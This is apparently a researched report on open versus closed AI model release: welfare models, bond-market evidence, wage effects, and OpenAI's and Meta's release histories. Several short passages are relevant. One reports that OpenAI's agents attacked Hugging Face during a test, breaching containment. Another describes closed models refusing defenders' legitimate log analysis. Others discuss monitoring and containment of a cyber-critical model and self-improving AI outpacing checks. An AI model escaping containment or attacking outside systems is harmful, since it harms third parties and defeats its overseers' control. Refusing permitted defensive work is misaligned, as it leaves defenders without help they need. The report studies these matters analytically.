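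Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on tests. They also find that customers would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if they lost access to open models, so most of the possible benefit had not yet reached them. Nagle suggests that customers stay with closed models because switching is a lot of work, they trust familiar brands, and closed providers can offer contractual assurances. Some of the estimated saving may therefore be what customers pay for things they want. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software.

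These estimates leave out the effect of open models on closed models' prices. A developer charging $10 may have to charge less once customers can get similar work for $3, so a buyer can gain from an open model without using it. Mozilla found that the cost of GPT-4-level performance had fallen from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and attributed much of the drop to open models. Better chips and more efficient methods would have lowered prices too.

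The strongest open models may cost much more than the example assumes. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, calculated in July 2026 that the median open-weight frontier model cost only about 15 percent less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the cheapest cost about 90 percent less. Many firms don't need the strongest model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes businesses using cheap open models for routine coding, summaries and customer service, and expensive ones for harder problems. A price cut is also most likely to affect a worker's job when the work is routine.

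Using data from Hugging Face, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to the developer. They conclude that companies must be choosing openness mainly for its longer-term benefits.

### Who has to wait when a laboratory withholds a model

The example so far treats AI as a tool for ordinary work, and the price of a task doesn't include harm from misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies with this harm included.

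A laboratory in his study already has a model that can be used for attack or defence. Three groups might use it:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency, can steal the weights, distil the model or find a foreign substitute.
- Opportunistic adversaries attack only if a tool is easy to get.
- Defenders are the many people and organisations that protect computer systems, and often lack the money or contacts to find a substitute.

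Workers are not among the groups.

The waiting time for a substitute is random. Commey describes it with a rate λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. In his baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which makes the average waits about 1.05 and 1.43 years. A discount rate ρ of 0.35 makes access now count for more than access later. If the laboratory withholds the model, the proportion of its discounted access time that a group still gets is

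λ ÷ (λ + ρ).

Withholding a model leaves sophisticated adversaries with 73 percent of their access (0.95 ÷ 1.30) and defenders with 67 percent (0.70 ÷ 1.05), so adversaries lose 27 percent and defenders lose 33 percent. Withholding puts defenders at a disadvantage whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do.

This is not yet a reason to publish the weights, because opportunistic adversaries would gain as well. Commey therefore calculates the overall welfare W of each release policy r:

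W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

Here b is the yearly benefit to users, including privacy, competition and local control. H is the yearly harm, made up of opportunistic misuse plus the harm that grows as sophisticated adversaries pull ahead of defenders. I is a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. The integral adds up the years and counts later ones less, so a constant benefit of 0.34 a year is worth 0.34 ÷ 0.35 = 0.97 in total.

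Putting Commey's baseline numbers into the formula gives the following results, in arbitrary units:

| | Controlled access | Immediate open release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to users | +0.23 | +0.97 |
| Harm from sophisticated adversaries | −1.62 | −1.03 |
| Opportunistic misuse | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Loss from being unable to recall the weights | 0 | −0.38 |
| **Welfare** | **−1.46** | **−1.11** |

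Open release is ahead of controlled access by 0.35, but only because its assumed benefits to users are 0.74 higher. If that advantage were about half as large, controlled access would be ahead. Better defence alone would not outweigh the extra misuse and the loss of recall. Commey did not measure the benefits to users, and he identifies their ranking across policies as the assumption that matters most.

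The worked example shows why they would be hard to measure. A buyer who switches to an open model saves $7, but most of that money used to go to the developer. Society gains mainly from tasks that nobody would have ordered at $10. Commey's benefits also leave out a worker's lost income unless someone chooses to subtract it.

The best policy in the baseline is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it after 1.72 years. It scores −1.07, slightly better than immediate release. The head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute. On Commey's numbers, a given defender has a 60 percent chance of doing this with a six-month window and a 72 percent chance with the full 1.72 years, so most of the protection comes in the first six months. Releasing the weights with few restrictions scores −1.96, the worst of the four.

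Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, the head start for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and release with few restrictions in 7 percent. These aren't the odds that each policy is right. When he allowed the assumptions to vary more widely, controlled access was best in 32 percent of cases. It did better where opportunistic misuse was high, and was best in 38 percent of cases in the top quarter of the range for misuse and under 3 percent in the bottom quarter. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes, which gives the paper its title, mattered less.

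The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how restrictions can slow defenders. The company's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial closed models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey notes that this doesn't prove public release was necessary. A provider could also give trusted defenders a private copy or an emergency exemption.

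A laboratory's choice about releasing a model is a poor guide to what is best for everyone. It has a reason to keep the model closed, the $8 a task, even when secrecy protects no one, and if it wants to undercut a rival, it has a reason to publish even when misuse will harm other people.

### What bond prices suggest

Commey had to assume the benefits of openness, but financial markets might show what benefits investors expect. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares how interest rates on American bonds changed around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. The 23 open releases include models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and the 24 closed ones include models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

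A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it. Economists expect long-term yields to rise if people come to believe that they will be much richer in future, or that humanity may not survive, because either belief gives them less reason to save. An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that yields fell around AI releases, but nearly all the AI models it covered were closed.

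Björkegren follows yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. The table gives his estimates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

| 30-year US government bonds | After closed releases | After open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bonds | Down 13 to 18 | Up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | Down 7 to 10 | Up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

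Corporate bonds with terms above three years moved much like ordinary government bonds. A 15-basis-point rise in yield would cut the price of a typical 30-year bond by about 2.5 percent. With open and closed releases combined, the effect was close to zero.

The statistical evidence for a difference between the two kinds of release is stronger than the evidence for a rise in yields after open releases. The difference remained when Björkegren left out individual releases, used shorter or longer periods, or controlled for other economic news. However, it was smaller over short periods and lost statistical significance in some of the samples that left out releases. In several of these tests, the rise after open releases was hard to distinguish from the ordinary movement of yields. He found no similar difference by models' test scores or by whether open models came from China.

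The sample is small for such a noisy market. Each release has a period of 31 trading days, so the 47 periods total 1,457 days, roughly twice the number of trading days in the whole span. Many days therefore fall in more than one period. Björkegren's method separates the overlapping effects by assuming that they add up. It also assumes that companies didn't happen to publish open models when yields were rising for other reasons.

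Even if the releases did move the market, several explanations are possible. Investors might expect open AI to bring more growth, or they might think it more likely to end in catastrophe, and yields would rise in both cases. They might expect many ordinary firms to borrow money to build their own systems, which would raise yields without making anyone more optimistic. Expected inflation probably explains part of the difference too, because the difference is about 40 percent smaller for inflation-protected bonds. The study therefore offers some evidence that investors see open and closed AI differently, but not that they think either is better.

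Share prices would be a more direct test of who gains. If open models destroy developers' profits, shares in companies that sell closed models should fall when a rival publishes its weights. Björkegren found hints of this for large American technology firms in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. Commentators blamed the release of DeepSeek's R1 for a sharp fall in the shares of the chip company Nvidia in January 2025. That seems to conflict with the worked example, in which open release does not change the chip owner's income. But investors also thought R1 had needed unusually little computing power, so an equally efficient closed model might have alarmed them just as much.

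### Wages when computers can do all the work

Neither study covers what happens to the worker in the example. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, which is $2 a task in the example. An employer wouldn't pay a person more than that for long unless the customer particularly wanted a human.

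This doesn't necessarily make everyone poor. If computing is scarce and very productive, the amount needed to replace a surgeon could be expensive, so she could still earn a lot. Average pay in Restrepo's model ends up higher than before AGI. But wages stop rising with the economy, and the labour share, the proportion of national income paid to workers, approaches zero. In an invented example, if total income grew from 100 to 10,000 while wages grew from 60 to 70, workers would be slightly better off, but their share would fall from 60 percent to 0.7 percent.

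Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share has usually been good for wages. Automation makes the economy more productive, so workers can earn more from a smaller share of a larger total. They estimate that the falling share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. However, people were needed for most work throughout that period, so the estimate provides little evidence about an economy in which they aren't.

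Until AI can do everything, its effect on pay depends on what a worker does. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into three groups. The wages of those who compete directly with AI fall along with its price. The wages of those who work only in other industries and don't compete with it rise in line with the economy. Workers who help build AI and also work alongside it elsewhere gain the most.

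In that model, AI gets cheaper because it becomes more productive. A price cut caused by open release would presumably hurt the first group in the same way. It might help the people who build AI less, since removing a developer's profit doesn't make their work more productive and leaves the developer less money to pay them.

None of these wage models distinguishes open from closed AI. Studies that do, such as Jamison and Yu's and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), mainly examine why developers choose openness and how they compete. Restrepo's result is closer to the open case, because the wage in it depends only on the cost of computing and not on a developer's profit.

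*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) comes closest to connecting the two subjects. It simulates an economy that pays foreign owners for much of its AI. The owners' rent settles at about an eighth of national output if their pricing power stays the same as automation spreads, and reaches about a quarter if their pricing power grows. Competition from open models could help keep the rent near the lower figure, though the simulation doesn't test this. Even at the lower rent, foreigners eventually own about 70 percent of the country's capital, so cheaper models alone wouldn't keep the income at home.

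In the worked example, the developer's high price protects the worker's pay, but only until the developer lowers that price. If there were no checking or other costs, the worker could charge up to $10 a task when competing with the closed service but only $3 when competing with the open model. As a customer, though, she gains from open models because the things she buys become cheaper. How much she gains depends on what she buys. AI can make software and design very cheap, but it doesn't create more land, so if someone spends half her income on rent, her largest bill may not fall at all.

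## OpenAI: why it stopped releasing its best models

A developer that publishes its best model gives up most of what it could earn by selling access to it. So when a company says it is keeping a model closed for safety, outsiders have reason to ask whether the real motive was money. OpenAI's case is unusually well documented because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, made many internal emails public. Before OpenAI had anything to sell, its leaders discussed their plan to become less open as AGI approached. But that plan doesn't explain most of what the company later kept closed.

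### A promise with a condition

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In the founding announcement, which Conn reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (2015), its founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". They said they would encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. They did not promise to publish everything, and six months earlier Altman had told Musk that they would keep discussing which work to open-source, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

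The word "safely" is missing from that sentence in OpenAI's current copy of *Introducing OpenAI* (2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the sentence with "safely" in it the day after the announcement, so the word was there at the start. Without it, the promise looks unconditional, and the company's later secrecy looks like a bigger break than it was.

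Three weeks after the announcement, Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival laboratory DeepMind, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Internal Tech Emails reproduces the exchange. Hassabis cited a blog post by Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*. Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the post for Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder. In his summary, the concern was a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superintelligence, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind.

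Sutskever concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He read the company's name as a promise that everybody would benefit from AI once it existed, but thought it "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) quoted this in reply to Musk's lawsuit, but its main text left out the parenthesis that followed. In the full email, which sdan (2024) copied to GitHub, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Openness was therefore partly a way to attract researchers, and he already expected it to end.

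OpenAI made the expectation public in its 2018 Charter, writing that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while research on safety, policy and standards would become more important to share. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. This would typically happen once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

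### Bostrom on openness near the end of a race

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined the same problem at length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017). He used "openness" mostly to mean publishing code and scientific ideas as soon as possible.

He expected the short-term effects to be good, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. The medium-term effects were harder to judge, because firms might invest less in research if rivals could copy the results, but laboratories that shared results would avoid repeating one another's work. He expected growth to outweigh any harm to jobs, as it had with earlier automation, though the transition would hurt some workers badly.

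His main worry was the final stage before superintelligence. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A laboratory two years ahead can stop to do this work, but one three months ahead will lose its lead to any rival that skips it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs much more slowly than an unsafe one. With more competitors, it is also more likely that one of them will be reckless.

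On the other side, openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, which was Musk's stated reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom uses a simple model to show how sharing helps small groups. Suppose building AGI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a team of *n* people working in secret has found all of them with probability

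(1 − e^(−nry))^k.

With *ry* = 0.1 and three ideas needed, a team of ten is about 290 times as likely to succeed as a person working alone. If everyone shares their ideas and only one is still missing, the team is less than seven times as likely to find it. Openness gives outsiders a much better chance, but the winner could be a small group that nobody is watching. This matters most if chips are plentiful and only a new idea is missing. If chips are the bottleneck, openness favours whoever already has the money to buy them.

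Openness about capabilities means telling outsiders what AI systems can do and what their developers expect next. It gives governments and the public time to prepare without showing rivals how to build the systems. Bostrom still thought its effects were mixed, because laboratories that know how close their rivals are may race harder. He saw much less reason to keep safety techniques secret. A company can publish its safety research and a model's test results while withholding the model's weights and training method.

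Bostrom also considered starting open and closing later, which was Sutskever's plan. This could bring the early benefits of openness and avoid the later dangers. But if a laboratory can close whenever it likes, its early openness is not a credible promise to share advanced AI. The public also cannot simply trust a laboratory's good intentions, since Bostrom expected most groups to consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful, whether or not they were.

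His analysis doesn't apply exactly to open weights. Unlike a scientific paper, a published model gives rivals the result of an expensive training run, but it doesn't by itself show them how to train a better one.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI first held back a model's weights in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2. The model could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and Chatham House quotes OpenAI's fear that people would use the full version to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". This stated concern had little to do with a race to AGI. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

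Altman wrote in 2026 that the concern about GPT-2 was "misplaced" but had led the company to "iterative deployment", releasing more capable models step by step so that society can adapt. A developer can do this without publishing weights, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it offered GPT-3 only as a paid service. OpenAI said that the income would fund its research, that few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and that it could cut off people who misused the service.

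In February 2023 OpenAI said "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", which overstates how open its founders had meant to be. A month later, it released GPT-4 without disclosing even the model's size or training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to matter more as models grew more powerful.

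Altman had also seen open releases as a way to hinder competitors. In an October 2022 email, he told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before the start-up Stability AI or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from publishing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". GPT-3 was two years old by then, so OpenAI would have given up little advantage. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published the email after it emerged in Musk's lawsuit.

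### The return to open weights

After GPT-2, OpenAI didn't release another open-weight language model until 2025. That January, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not the highest priority. In August the company published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Two days later it released its new flagship, GPT-5, but kept its weights private.

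Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, because an attacker with the weights could do the same. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the results for biology. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

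The researchers concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could already do with open models. The added risk was small partly because Chinese companies had already published similar models, and OpenAI accepted it.

The tests also suggest that biological risk alone is a poor explanation for why OpenAI kept o3 closed. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its own threshold for high biological or cyber risk. It might still have wanted a wider safety margin before releasing the weights of a stronger model, but it released the weights of another model that scored almost as well as o3 on a dangerous subject.

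### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

The evidence for a safety motive is much stronger for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model whose dangerous capabilities reach the "High" threshold, and also during development if they reach the "Critical" threshold. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

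OpenAI had also just seen a failure of containment, when its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment. The company paused some training while it improved both.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first only to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI put tighter limits on Astra's strongest hacking abilities. It admitted that the limits would also block some legitimate work to fix security flaws, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

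Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains the initial limit on access as a chance for businesses to fix vulnerabilities. This resembles the head start for defenders in Commey's study of release policies, except that OpenAI then widened access to a closed service instead of publishing the weights. The company had signed an open letter defending open-weight models weeks earlier, in July.

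Brockman told reporters at the launch that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. The restrictions followed from tests of what Astra could do to computer systems, so they didn't depend on whether he was right. Outsiders can check such tests more easily than a claim about AGI. By announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI was open about capabilities in Bostrom's sense while keeping the model itself closed.

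The framework does let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Fortune (2025) that this clause pointed to a race to the bottom. Critics also objected when OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing, a change that Fortune (2026) reported. This change is weaker evidence than the clause, because the new wording closely matches the mission in the 2018 Charter.

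### Safety, computing costs or commercial advantage?

Sutskever made the safety argument in his 2016 email, three years before OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, so the company can't have invented it as an excuse once it had products to protect. But he was writing about withholding science close to AGI, and OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its best models in 2020, when few people thought AGI was close. It also kept the weights private after deciding that its fears about GPT-2 had been exaggerated. Concern about misuse may have contributed, since a closed service lets the company block abusive customers.

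OpenAI needed investors because computing was expensive. It says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, although it had announced commitments of $1 billion. In 2017 its leaders realised that AGI would require billions. In an email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that the hardware might cost less than $10 billion in total. The company created its for-profit arm in 2019. According to The Fletcher School, Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and had invested more than $13 billion in total by 2024.

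High training costs are largely a commercial reason to keep a model's weights private. Investors expect a return, which is harder to earn when competitors can offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it. Other companies have published models that were expensive to train, so high costs don't by themselves force a developer to withhold the weights.

The commercial argument appears in the emails as early as January 2018, when a correspondent, anonymous in sdan's copy, told Musk that OpenAI couldn't match Google's spending and that its open research might be helping Google "for free". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, though he was mainly endorsing its proposal that Tesla should fund OpenAI. Altman's email of 2022 and Sutskever's remark about GPT-4 are better evidence, because both men were then running OpenAI and explaining its choices.

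These documents are a biased sample, because OpenAI chose which emails to publish in its own defence in 2024 and Musk's lawyers had the opposite incentive. Even so, commercial advantage best explains why OpenAI kept its leading models closed from GPT-3 to GPT-5, whether or not they had crossed its danger thresholds. The extra limits on Astra, which cost the company some sales, are better explained by safety. Safety would also be a good reason not to publish Astra's weights, but OpenAI had withheld the weights of every flagship since GPT-3, so it would probably have withheld Astra's even if the model had been less dangerous.

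### Automation was not a stated reason

None of these documents gives the expected automation of work as a reason to open or close a model. The Charter's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, but its clause on publishing mentions only safety and security. The founders didn't discuss jobs in their 2015 announcement. Automation may still have mattered indirectly, because a system that could do most paid work would be extremely valuable to a company that kept it closed.

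OpenAI treats jobs and openness as separate issues. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports training, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, tax reform and public wealth funds. It also presents free access to ChatGPT as a way for everyone to share in the opportunities AI creates, but doesn't propose open weights for that purpose.

OpenAI can change the terms of that access. Altman has acknowledged that the company might one day have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", meaning it would give users less freedom to protect society. People who depend on OpenAI's models for a living could then lose some of what they rely on, even if the company had good safety reasons for the change.

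## Meta: from open models to closed ones and part of the way back

Publishing a model costs Meta less than it costs OpenAI, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg made this point in his July 2024 letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", writing that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Two years later, Meta sells access and keeps its best models closed. Zuckerberg now expects superintelligence within a few years and wants everyone to have it.

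### Three texts in two years

The 2024 letter came out with the open-weight model Llama 3.1. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that Apple was a major reason for it. Meta's apps run on iPhones, so Apple decides what Meta can offer there, and Zuckerberg didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He wanted Llama to become the industry standard and said this would require its models to be open "generation after generation." He expected the next year's models to be among the best in the industry but gave no date for superintelligence.

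In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" because Meta had seen its AI systems begin to improve themselves. He accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". He said Meta would instead give each person an AI that served their own goals, but would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases.

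The third and longest text, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared on 10 August 2026.

| | July 2024 | July 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | Llama among the best models within a year | Superintelligence "in sight"; this decade decisive | Superintelligence in the next few years |
| **Work** | AI makes people more productive | AI should serve personal goals, not automate all work | More employment over time |
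| **Release** | Every generation open | Careful about what to open | "Some" open models |

Zuckerberg's timetable is less certain than his August essay suggests. A month earlier, he had said that AI agents were advancing more slowly than he had expected. Agents are central to his plan, since he wants everyone to have one that works around the clock on their health, finances and career. A delay of a year or so would still fit "the next few years", but he doesn't mention the setback in the essay.

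### What Meta released

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open, restrictive licence |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Open, restrictive licence |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open, restrictive licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open, permissive licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open, with a limit on large businesses |

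Llama 4 was a disappointment. Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise the model's test scores, according to Fortune (2026). Two months after the launch, Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In December 2025 Bloomberg's sources expected the next model to be closed so that Meta could sell access to it, according to The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*. They also said that support for openness inside the company had faded after Llama 4.

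Muse Spark followed in April 2026 and was Meta's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In a June interview covered by Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026), Wang gave a safety reason for keeping the model closed. He said it had set off internal alerts during development, including some about biological risks, and that such risks were "much harder" to reduce once a model was open. He also conceded that Muse Spark was not as good as the leading models.

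The alerts may have mattered, but safety is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At least four months before the launch, Meta was reportedly already planning to sell access to a closed model.

In August Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. It also promised to publish the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Nine weeks later Meta released the weights of a modified version, Muse Spark Open. It builds on Muse Spark 1.2 and adds safety training for use outside Meta's own controls, according to a SiliconANGLE report cited in Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026).

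According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta says that Muse Spark Open met release criteria drawn from the company's own safety framework. The additional training should help people who use the model without modifying it, but it offers much less protection against someone who tries to remove the safeguards.

Three days before publishing those weights, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a stronger, closed model. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Zuckerberg's August essay suggests a commercial reason as well. He writes that rivals copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A company that believes this has good reason to publish a model only after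 it has a better one to sell. Altman had proposed something similar in 2022, when he wanted to publish a model about as capable as the two-year-old GPT-3.

Fortune (2026) suggests further motives for the return to openness. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and open weights set it apart from both and gave it an argument for political support. In July, Meta had also signed an open letter defending open-weight models.

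### Safety through a balance of power

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects the idea that developers could make one superintelligence good for everybody. People disagree about what matters, so any single system would have to put some people's values above others'. He would rather rely on people with competing interests to keep one another in check, as they do in a democracy. That works only if nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else, so he concludes that everyone should have superintelligence.

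He gives three examples. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, she could win in court even when she was wrong, but if everyone had one, cases would turn on their merits. One person with a superintelligent hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to repair their own software. A single business with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but if many businesses had it, they would compete to make new things.

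The lawyer example assumes that having the same model makes the two sides equal. Suppose a tenant and a company that owns 10,000 flats use the same AI lawyer. The tenant can afford one hour of computing. The company pays for 1,000 hours, which its AI uses to search every earlier case and test hundreds of arguments against a simulated judge. The tenant is better off than with no lawyer, but the company still has an advantage.

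Zuckerberg relies on this difference when he discusses crime. He writes that the police and the military will stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power and can get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". If he is right, more computing power would give the landlord the same kind of advantage.

Zuckerberg's argument works better for computer security, because a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. He points out that companies have used open models to deal with recent attacks, as Hugging Face did in July. But an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed, and many small organisations take months to install updates. Zuckerberg accepts that there is a near-term problem. He wants developers to help the government secure critical systems, and to give it unfinished versions of new models so it can start before their public release.

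Wide access to AI could prevent one company from using it to dominate every market. Such access wouldn't remove other advantages, such as owning the chips or already having billions of users, as Meta does.

Biology is the hardest case for relying on a balance of power, and Zuckerberg treats it separately. If everyone had a superintelligent biologist, one person could release a virus, and others would still need time to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. He argues that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He favors controlling dangerous materials, speeding up the approval of treatments, and changing the strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

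Waiting for warning signs makes some sense for a closed service, which the developer can restrict the same day, but much less for open weights, which Meta couldn't recall.

### AI that improves itself

Late in the essay, Zuckerberg considers what would happen if AI could improve itself without people. He thinks any laboratory that didn't use a substantial share of its computing power for self-improvement would fall behind. He also sees that self-improvement could destroy the balance he wants, because a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from the same electricity.

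The arithmetic is worse for his plan than he suggests. If such a system had 2 percent of the world's computing power and used it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else, it would have the equivalent of 200 units to their 98. It would need only about 1 percent to match them. Giving people the great majority of the machines, as he proposes, would therefore not be enough unless they also got the improved software soon.

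Publishing the improved model would spread it quickly but also let others start self-improving systems of their own. Zuckerberg doesn't say whether Meta would publish it, but he calls it most dangerous for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. Selling access to Muse Wonder is consistent with that view, since he objects to models that nobody outside the company can use.

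He also hopes that several laboratories will reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another. But such a close race would leave each of them little time to make its systems safe, as Bostrom warned.

Zuckerberg also argues that people won't hand sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use personal agents, developers must already have solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want. But people can trust a product that has a hidden fault, especially if the fault shows only in unusual situations. And a billion agents running on the same model might all fail in the same way, so they would be poor checks on one another. Zuckerberg recognises part of this problem and says the balance would be stronger if laboratories gave their models different values. Open weights could also add variety, because users can retrain a model, though the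 retrained copies would probably still share many of the original's weaknesses.

### Can scarce computing power protect jobs?

Zuckerberg says the greatest contribution of superintelligence will be "invention, not automation." He argues that people will keep their jobs because computing power will always be finite, and if AI can invent enormously valuable things, it would be wasteful to spend that power on work people already do.

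This is an application of comparative advantage, the principle economists use to explain why a country can gain from importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself. What matters is how much of one thing a producer gives up to make another. In an invented example, a machine running AI and a person can each spend an hour designing new products or writing reports:

| Output per hour | Designs | Reports |
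|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 50 |
| Person | 0.1 | 5 |

The machine is 100 times as good as the person at designing and ten times as good at writing reports. But in the time the machine takes to write a report, it could do a fifth of a design (10 ÷ 50), while in the time the person takes to write one, they could do only a fiftieth (0.1 ÷ 5). So it is more productive to let the machine design and the person write.

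If a design is worth $100, an hour of machine time earns $1,000, and using the machine to write a report means giving up $20 of design income. An employer would pay a person up to $20 to write the report instead, if customers value it that much. That comes to $100 an hour, so the person has a well-paid job even though the machine is better at everything.

The most she can earn per hour is

value of a machine hour × (her reports per hour ÷ the machine's reports per hour).

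Her pay therefore depends on how valuable the machine's time is, and on how much better the machine is at her job:

| | Value of a machine hour | Machine's reports per hour | Her highest hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $1,000 | 50 | $100 |
| The machine gets better at reports | $1,000 | 250 | $20 |
| Instead, designs become worth only $5 each | $50 | 50 | $5 |
| Both changes happen | $50 | 250 | $1 |

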